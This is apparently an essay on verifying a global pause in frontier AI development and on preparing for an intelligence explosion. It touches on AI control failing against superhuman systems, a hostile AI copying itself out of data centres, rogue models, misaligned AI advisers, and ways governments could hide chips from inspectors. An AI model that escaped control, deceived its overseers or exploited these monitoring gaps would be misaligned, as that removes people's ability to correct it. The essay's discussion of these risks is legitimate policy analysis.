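Neither government would trust the other's claim to have stopped. Most proposals for verification focus on compute, because frontier AI requires it. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) describes how governments can control where chips go or change the chips so that they are easier to monitor.

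#### Counting the chips

Few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip as it leaves the factory. For existing chips, MIRI's treaty would give countries 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Nobody could scrap a broken chip without supervision, since owners might otherwise report working chips as broken and hide them.

Smuggling is the obvious obstacle to tracing chips, because official sales records are a poor guide to where smuggled chips ended up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Plan A* still estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of all existing chips, because most of them are in very large data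 centres.

Even if they are right, the remaining 1.5 percent is a lot of compute. Epoch's estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents, so 1.5 percent would be 30,000. Running at half their top speed, that many H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about 19 hours, so a government that hid them could break the limit every day.

An intelligence explosion would be much harder to hide, because running experiments and large numbers of AI researchers also takes compute. *Plan A* estimates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of China's chips would need more than a decade. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

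#### Finding the data centres

The largest data centres are hard to hide, and MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. For smaller sites, it would rely on each country's own authorities to search sales records, interview technicians and investigate smuggling.

A government that wanted to cheat would not search hard for hidden chips. It could divide its own 30,000 among ten sites of 3,000 each, too small for foreign agencies to detect reliably. But training across distant sites is slower, and every extra site adds people who might reveal the secret.

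#### Checking what the chips do

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering customers' questions does, so one option is to restrict the connections between servers. Another is to attach devices that record what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars and add at most about 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre.

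The equipment for verifying a halt isn't ready. Astral Codex Ten says preparing it would take one or two years, and MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years for secure controls built into the chips. If AI can do the work of the best AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, a halt might have to begin with inspectors in the data centres or many of the chips switched off.

MIRI's 2025 treaty also leaves a gap that has since grown, because it mainly restricts training. MIRI warned that if a model could already do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would take more invasive measures. By September 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research. An inspector may find it hard to tell a model inventing a better training method from one writing ordinary software for a customer.

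#### Inspecting and penalising

Under MIRI's treaty, countries would look for forbidden research by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and spying on one another. Such monitoring is feasible partly because, by MIRI's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could escalate to disabling the forbidden project.

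All this would work better against a small country than against the United States or China. The treaty's council, which would at first include only those two, approves surprise inspections and decides by consensus, so each might be able to block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the other's fear that, if it cheated, its rival would resume development too.

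### How better methods erode a cap

A cap on training compute limits capability only while training methods stay the same. Suppose better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by g every year. After t years, a training run at a fixed cap achieves what would once have taken

g^t

times as much compute. MIRI uses a threefold annual improvement, from a 2024 study of past progress. At that rate, a fixed cap allows 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective compute after five years. To keep capability where it was, governments would have to divide the cap by the same number.

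Threefold may now be too low. The estimates that Barnett cites go as high as sixtyfold, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If methods also improved twice as fast, each year would bring two years' worth of gains, so threefold would become ninefold. (METR measured capability rather than training efficiency, so ninefold is only an illustration. A halt that kept AI out of AI research would also slow this down.)

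| Annual improvement in methods | Effective compute under a fixed cap after five years | Time until a falling cap reaches 1 percent of its original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 2.5 times | 25 years |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 9-fold | 59,000 times | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | 778 million times | 1.1 years |

One percent of MIRI's cap is 10²² calculations, which 16 H100s can do in about a week. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, governments would within about four years be trying to prevent training runs that fit in a small office. The largest cluster they could safely leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to less than one H100 in about two and a half years. MIRI accepts that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, but it doubts that governments could monitor them and thinks it would be wrong to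 do so anyway.

This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. The restriction doesn't have to be perfect. If it slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.2-fold a year, a falling cap would take 25 years to reach the level of 16 chips running for a week. But one discovery can undo years of enforcement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. MIRI's treaty would let the head of its technical body lower the caps immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

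Under Plan A, capability would still rise, but the aim is for most of the increase to come from larger training runs instead of better methods. The reasoning is that a secret project can copy a method but not a giant data centre. However, the plan also requires companies to publish their methods, so a secret project could copy them without stealing them.

### If the halt breaks down

Companies and governments might resume the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped. Tom Davidson works through this problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of K, the explosion is faster by a factor of

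5^(log₁₀ K)

which is 25 in 2033 and 625 in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 14 hours if it broke down in 2040. A country could also gain a sudden advantage by using all the published methods that the agreement had forbidden.

Davidson points out that how bad this is depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster changes little. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, Plan A could make one possible by building the chips. Sceptics who expect a shortage of compute to stall the feedback loop therefore have a particular reason to worry about this plan.

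Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada, within America's. If one country broke the agreement, the other could destroy or seize its data centres, and both would lose most of the compute they had gained since the deal.

This requires each country to detect cheating and respond within days, even though the cheating country might use millions of AI agents to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson's biggest doubt is whether the other country would retaliate. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, each country would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical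 economy. If a government deliberated for a week, the intelligence explosion might be over before it acted. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval, but this would let AI make one of the decisions that people most need to control.

He leans towards freezing chip production first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could always add chips later, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. The main drawback is that making AI more capable by adding chips is probably safer than doing so by improving software. With enough chips, companies can run very large models that reason in text people can read, whereas smaller models might have to reason in a form people can't follow. Better software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. MIRI's treaty restricts training and research,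 but leaves existing chips in place and allows production of new ones. MIRI accepts that scrapping the chips and the industry that makes them would be safer in one respect, because a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

### Who would hold the power

An authority able to stop AI development everywhere could abuse its power. MIRI's proposed treaty would track chips, inspect training code and monitor researchers. Either the United States or China could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. MIRI accepts that governments could misuse some of these measures, but argues that not halting would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control a superintelligence, if anyone did.

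The chip rules would barely affect ordinary people at first. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. This is a good argument as long as dangerous training takes thousands of such chips, but it gets weaker as better methods reduce the number needed. A government that had failed to slow research might then be tempted to monitor much smaller computers.

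Plan A would also shrink America's lead over China. In Davidson's figures, America has about ten times as much compute as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. China would also have caught up on methods. He fears that if the deal then collapsed, China could win the race and a single dictator could rule the world, though he thinks Plan A lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises this risk. The smaller American lead is one of the main reasons to expect China to sign, since it is now losing the race, but it is also a reason for Washington to refuse.

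### What people would give up

A long halt would delay medicines and other inventions. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to the campaigner Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence. It argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it, and that AI might, for example, design a universal vaccine or help prevent famine or an asteroid strike.

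This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than a temporary one. Suppose that advanced AI could prevent other disasters that have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending civilisation. A ten-year halt would add about one percentage point of risk from those disasters, and would be worthwhile on this measure if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar comparison without the numbers, and concludes that the right delay is decades rather than centuries.

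The proposals also leave room for much of what people want from AI. MIRI's treaty would exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. In the Plan A scenario, economic output grows by about 85 percent in one year in the early 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Those figures depend on the same forecasts that make the group want a slowdown. If AI turns out to be much less powerful than the group expects, both the benefits of Plan A and the danger from AI would be smaller.

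Some people worry that a halt would never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, compares them to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget about it. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since some countries gave it up and have been slow to return to it.

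### Political will in late 2026

MIRI admits that no government is ready to sign its treaty, and proposes smaller steps that could lead to it. Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did happen, there would be about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats the United States as though a frightened president could just give orders. Private companies own the data centres, courts protect their property, Congress controls federal spending, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. These are serious obstacles to a ten-year agreement, especially one that puts American data centres where China can destroy them. They matter less for a first step such as a domestic limit on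 compute for AI research, which Congress could pass as an ordinary law.

Rodriguez notes that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump raised the possibility of further controls, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue*. By September he was saying the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

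Amodei wants to pace AI development but considers stopping it neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland disagrees and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Because the pause would come before the negotiations, American companies would give up some of their lead before they knew whether China would agree.

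Paul Christiano has called for a pause that would not depend on a treaty. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He warns that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the American companies could no longer risk slowing down, even if they saw their models going wrong. He gave a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. His pause has a clear end but would not solve alignment. It would mainly keep a later slowdown possible.

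#### China

Chinese official statements about AI have become more alarmed. On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay on the challenges of governing AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026). It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) had argued that slowing down a little was better than risking an irreversible disaster. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar official statements, including one that compares uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse".

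None of this is an offer to halt. A follow-up, Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for red lines and for AI to stay under human control at all times, but proposes that countries start with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. It also opposes imposing one model of regulation on everyone, which could make a common cap harder to negotiate. Qing Yuan blames unilateral export controls for damaging trust, so China might want those controls lifted as part of any deal.

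Still, these statements weaken the argument that China would never consider a limit because it doesn't take the danger seriously. The Chinese and US governments can also build on their leaders' agreement in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, reported in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

#### Britain

On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a tipping point and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he was relying on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

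10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out a compact with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors. The compact would not stop anyone from training a more capable model, though the independent checks could help verify a limit if governments later agreed on one.

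The United States is not well prepared to join in. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Burnham hopes the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will sign the compact at its November 2027 summit, but he acknowledges the world cannot wait that long to act.

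## Preparing for an explosion that is not prevented

Governments may never agree on a halt, or may agree too late. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion therefore doubt that anyone can be relied on to stop it, and concentrate on preparing for it. They think preparation could make a large difference to how it goes.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the fullest case for this view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that even obedient machines would bring changes faster than existing institutions could handle. They reject the idea that everything depends on alignment, so that people either fail at it and lose power for good, or succeed and let the machines solve every other problem.

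### A century of change in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine packing everything people discovered between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

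People would still think and learn at their usual speed, and elections would come no more often. For them, it would be like living through the whole century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If their thinking sped up as well, the same events would just happen sooner.

The case for expecting something like this rests on growth rates. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort was growing about 4 percent a year and AI labour about 25-fold. AI labour was growing that fast because companies had roughly 2.5 times as much compute for running models each year, and better methods got about ten times as much work out of the same compute. AI's contribution to research starts out small, but at that rate it would far exceed the human contribution within a year or two of matching it.

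In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human contribution, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the cautious scenario still exceeds it by a factor of about a thousand.

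This argument does not depend on a runaway feedback loop, in which AI's improvements to its own software keep accelerating progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give such a loop only about even odds, and their cautious scenario assumes it doesn't happen. So people who expect the loop to stall may still have a reason to prepare.

The "century" is an average across fields, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fast progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine or particle physics. That makes the forecast easier to defend but less useful for planning, because rapid progress in mathematics would not bring equally rapid progress in weapons. Dangers that depend on software would probably arrive much sooner than those that depend on factories and laboratories.

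### Dangers that remain if the machines obey

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their list of challenges with AI takeover, but most of the others, such as new weapons, could arise even if every machine did what its owner wanted. They estimate that one deadly insect-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. If robots built factories that built more robots, countries could also build far larger nuclear arsenals than they have now.

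Other items on the list concern power and law. A ruler with loyal machines might never lose office. The first company to reach the asteroids' resources could turn a short technological lead into a permanent one. Lawmakers might have to decide whether digital minds have rights before anyone knows whether such minds are conscious. AI could flood politics with persuasive falsehoods, or make people so suspicious that they ignore good advice.

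The list includes opportunities too, such as much higher incomes and AI mediators that could find agreements between rivals. Some items are remote, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't suggest working equally hard on all of them now.

### Which problems can wait

If AI will soon be much better than people at solving problems, it may be a waste to work on some of them today. A chemist who spends five years searching by hand for new drugs may find that an AI system repeats the whole search in a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave a problem for later unless at least one of these is true:

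1. The problem will arrive before AI that can solve it. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government, for example, and then control the more capable AI that comes later.
2. Some way of solving it will stop being available. They expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. Rules for mining asteroids might therefore be urgent even though the mining is not.
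3. Work now would make AI's help arrive earlier, improve it or give more people access to it. A government might need to change its purchasing rules before officials can use the best models.

By this test, defences against engineered viruses cannot wait, but most work on molecular manufacturing can, because that technology will probably come late.

The test requires people to guess the order in which AI will gain abilities, and they could easily guess wrong. Preparing too early wastes some money, but the harm from waiting too long may be irreversible. It therefore makes sense to start early on any cheap preparation when the test's result is in doubt.

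### Particular preparations

The table shows what several preparations are for and how much notice they need. Most of the times are rough guesses.

| Preparation | Failure it addresses | Notice needed |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | A rival state or a criminal steals a frontier model | About three years for the highest level of security |
| Cyber defence | Attackers use AI to find software flaws faster than people fix them | Days for one repair, years for neglected systems |
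| Defence against engineered disease | Someone uses AI to make and release a dangerous virus | Months to screen DNA orders, years to equip buildings |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Each advance looks small, so nobody reacts | The time it takes to negotiate the trigger and carry out the response |
| Faster institutions | Governments decide too late, or decide badly in a hurry | Years |
| Safeguards against a seizure of power | A small group uses obedient AI to rule everyone else | Must be in place before anyone knows who will have the best AI |

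#### Model weights

If a thief copies the weights of a leading company's model, the company could immediately lose its lead and the time it hoped to spend on safety.

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, warned that if AI improved quickly, companies would have to start investing in protecting model weights immediately. In its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 32 percent. Guarding the network is therefore of little use if an employee can carry the weights out on a drive.

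RAND's highest standard, Security Level 5, is meant to withstand the most capable states. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says this requires protection against hacking, physical intrusion, disloyal insiders and supply-chain tampering. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the parts that companies must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware.

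The task force wanted American companies to be able to reach this level of security within three years, as Thiergart said in *Security* (2025). That would be around May 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects automated AI researchers to exist. An essay from the Institute for Progress proposes a national sprint to reach it. Even perfect security would not stop a company from misusing its own model, or rivals from building a similar one.

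#### Hacking and disease

Tools that find flaws in software help both attackers and defenders. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that people have lived with superhuman tools of this kind for years. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems and can test them before attackers do.

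During the transition, teenagers brought down major websites before defences caught up. Kapoor and Narayanan expect trouble again for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which often lack the staff to find or fix flaws. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of these systems and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

Giving attackers less to seize also helps. Luuk describes a "disaster waiting to happen", in which a machine capable of causing a catastrophe already exists and only a narrow permission check protects it. An intruder who gets past the check could cause the catastrophe without any new science. Operators could require someone to turn a physical key, so that hacking alone would not be enough.

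Kapoor and Narayanan would defend against engineered disease at the steps that come after a pathogen has been designed. An attacker still has to buy DNA, obtain equipment and learn laboratory skills, so suppliers can screen orders and governments can track dangerous materials. If three independent barriers each stopped 80 percent of attempts, fewer than 1 percent would get past all three. But an AI system that helped an attacker with every step would weaken all the barriers at once.

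Fist and Khan are less optimistic about biology than Kapoor and Narayanan are about software. They warn that virus design may favour attackers, because people may not be able to develop or distribute defences in time. A company can send a software fix to a billion computers in a day, whereas masks and vaccines have to reach people physically. This is a good reason to stockpile protective equipment before anyone knows which virus to expect.

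#### Triggers agreed in advance

An intelligence explosion might begin with a series of modest improvements, none of them alarming enough to make governments act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on an event that would mark the start, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research under supervision, so that point may not be far off.

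An alarm is of little use if people then have to debate what to do. Governments could agree on the response when they set the alarm. For example, outside evaluators would enter every frontier company within a week, and a waiting period for new models would begin unless lawmakers voted against it. The response would then go ahead even if lawmakers did nothing.

The threshold has to leave enough time for the response. Suppose the situation becomes dangerous when AI does 90 percent of the research, its share rises by 10 percentage points a month, and the response takes six months. A threshold of 50 percent would give only four months' notice, so it would have to be set at 30 percent. Lower thresholds cause more false alarms, which is a reason to start with measures that cause little disruption and can be reversed. If companies report their own figures, a company that dislikes the response has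 a reason to report a figure just below the threshold.

#### Faster institutions

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid strict rules for now but build the ability to regulate well later. That means hiring experts, arranging secure ways to test models and share information, and passing laws that give officials flexible powers. Each of these takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

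They also point out that institutions respond badly to exponential growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year.

Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this kind of readiness, even on measures with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing. A $1 billion programme with a 5 percent chance of working pays for itself on average if success would prevent more than $20 billion of harm. But few people understand frontier AI, and a wasteful programme would take them away from better ones.

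Officials could also decide faster with AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models. They want governments to fix this and train staff early, though an AI adviser that flatters a minister could also speed up bad decisions.

#### Seizures of power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If machines did those jobs and always obeyed, a ruler would no longer need the support of many people. Better alignment could make this danger worse, since it would make the machines obey more reliably.

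One safeguard is to decide in advance which orders an AI system should refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a system instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Its designers have to decide how sure it should be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. But a system that can refuse its operators is harder to correct, and someone who controls its weights could retrain it to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore also want data centres and chip production to be spread across several democracies, and many groups to have access to frontier models.

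Such rules are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit from breaking them. Suppose a country has a 20 percent chance of winning a race for total power, and values power by the square root of its share. The gamble is worth 0.2 to it, while a guaranteed fifth of the power is worth about 0.45, so it should accept a deal to share. Once it has won, however, keeping the deal means giving up four fifths of its power. A treaty offers little protection against a country that has become stronger than all the others combined, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that promises to share power are very hard to make credible.

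### Speeding up protective technologies

If dangerous technologies are coming anyway, people can try to have defenses against them ready first. The cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin calls a version of this idea "defensive acceleration". It changes the order in which technologies arrive, so it doesn't require anyone to agree to give anything up.

Installing a defence may take longer than inventing it. Suppose researchers produce a new way to attack every five years and discover the defence at the same time, but people need two years to install it. They are exposed for two years out of every five. If research becomes ten times faster but installation takes just as long, a new threat appears every six months, and people are always exposed to about four threats at a time. Protection that works against many threats is therefore especially valuable. Far-UVC lamps, for example, use a form of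 ultraviolet light to kill germs in the air and don't have to be redesigned for each new virus.

Such lamps are also almost useless for attacking anyone, but many other technologies are harder to classify as purely protective. A country with a truly effective missile shield could launch a nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a rival who expected this might strike before the shield was finished. Surveillance could catch someone building a biological weapon, but an autocrat could also use it to find dissidents.

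So the value of a defensive technology depends on whether it blocks an attack, whether it makes its owner freer to attack others, and whether everyone can have it. Masks and air cleaning do well on the last two counts. A tool for finding software flaws does well if the people responsible for the software get it first and have the staff to act on what it finds.

### Resilience without an explosion

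Narayanan and Kapoor make many of the same recommendations, though they expect no intelligence explosion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They think its effects will take decades and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. Their main policy is resilience, by which they mean making shocks, such as the theft of a model, less likely to cause harm and limiting any harm that does occur.

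"AI as Normal Technology" describes three groups of measures as worthwhile whatever happens: protecting democratic foundations such as a free press, building expertise in government, and taking practical steps such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protections. A fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. It includes releasing models openly and encouraging competition, so that defenders everywhere have good tools.

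Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat the policy. In their 2026 essay, they estimate that openly available models trail the frontier by only a few months, so restrictions would delay wider access only briefly. They also note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some, but encryption later became the basis of online banking.

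A convincing explanation for why governments neglect resilience is that it requires laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, while restricting a handful of companies may take only one order from the president.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on open models is riskier. They recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can take back a model once people have copied its weights, so changing course may then be impossible.

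The people who disagree with them about an explosion still share much of this agenda. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, both sides agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, AI can do virtually everything people can do. They had written that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeded, so the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic counts somewhat against their view.

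### If the first superintelligence is hostile

Most of these preparations assume that people will still be in charge. A law against seizing power would do little to stop a machine that can overpower the police, and a hostile superintelligence could probably get around DNA screening. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. In the joint statement, the *AI 2027* team accepts that control can work on weaker systems but expects it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

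How much this matters depends on how likely a hostile superintelligence is. If a preparation is useful only when people stay in control, someone who puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent will think the preparation nine times as likely to be useful as someone who puts the chance at 90 percent. The second person should spend most of their effort on alignment or prevention, but can still see some value in the preparation.

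Some preparations could also help against hostile machines, and may matter most in the months when AI is dangerous but not yet overwhelmingly capable. Secure data centres make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, and well-defended computers are harder for it to take over. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were far from unstoppable, and better defences might have kept them out.

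Other preparations could make a hostile AI more dangerous. If ministers learn to rely on AI advisers so that they can decide faster, a misaligned adviser gains influence over the government. A hostile AI would gain even more power if it took control of an automated army built to deter rivals. Both sides in the joint statement think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power, which also limits how much AI can speed up government decisions.

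### Whether preparing weakens prevention

A belief that an explosion is inevitable can weaken efforts to stop it, and preparation could do the same if it makes leaders feel safe. If an explosion carried a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and preparation and a slowdown each halved that risk, the two together would reduce it to 5 percent. But if the preparations persuaded a government to cancel the slowdown, the risk would be 10 percent, the same as with the slowdown alone.

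MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast assumes that companies keep scaling AI without a collective agreement to slow down. They do not say that an explosion is inevitable, and they list slowing it among the preparations. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier, which could work against prevention. If companies make the easy software improvements now, fewer will be left when AI takes over the research, so the fastest period might be less extreme. The reasoning is plausible, but nobody knows how close the dangerous point is, and an earlier start would leave less time for everything else in the table.

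Winter and Bullock think a treaty banning frontier AI development is a bad idea with no realistic chance in the near future, but they argue that people who want one should support building government capacity in the meantime. This seems right, since officials who can measure how much research AI is doing could use the same figures to trigger an emergency response, enforce a waiting period or check compliance with a treaty. Secure model weights would also make a slowdown less risky, as Christiano argued.

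Slowing down also gives preparations time to work. Suppose a security programme takes 36 months and an explosion is 24 months away. A 12-month pause gives the programme enough time to finish if it starts today, but if it starts only when the pause begins, just a third of the work will be done by the time the pause ends.
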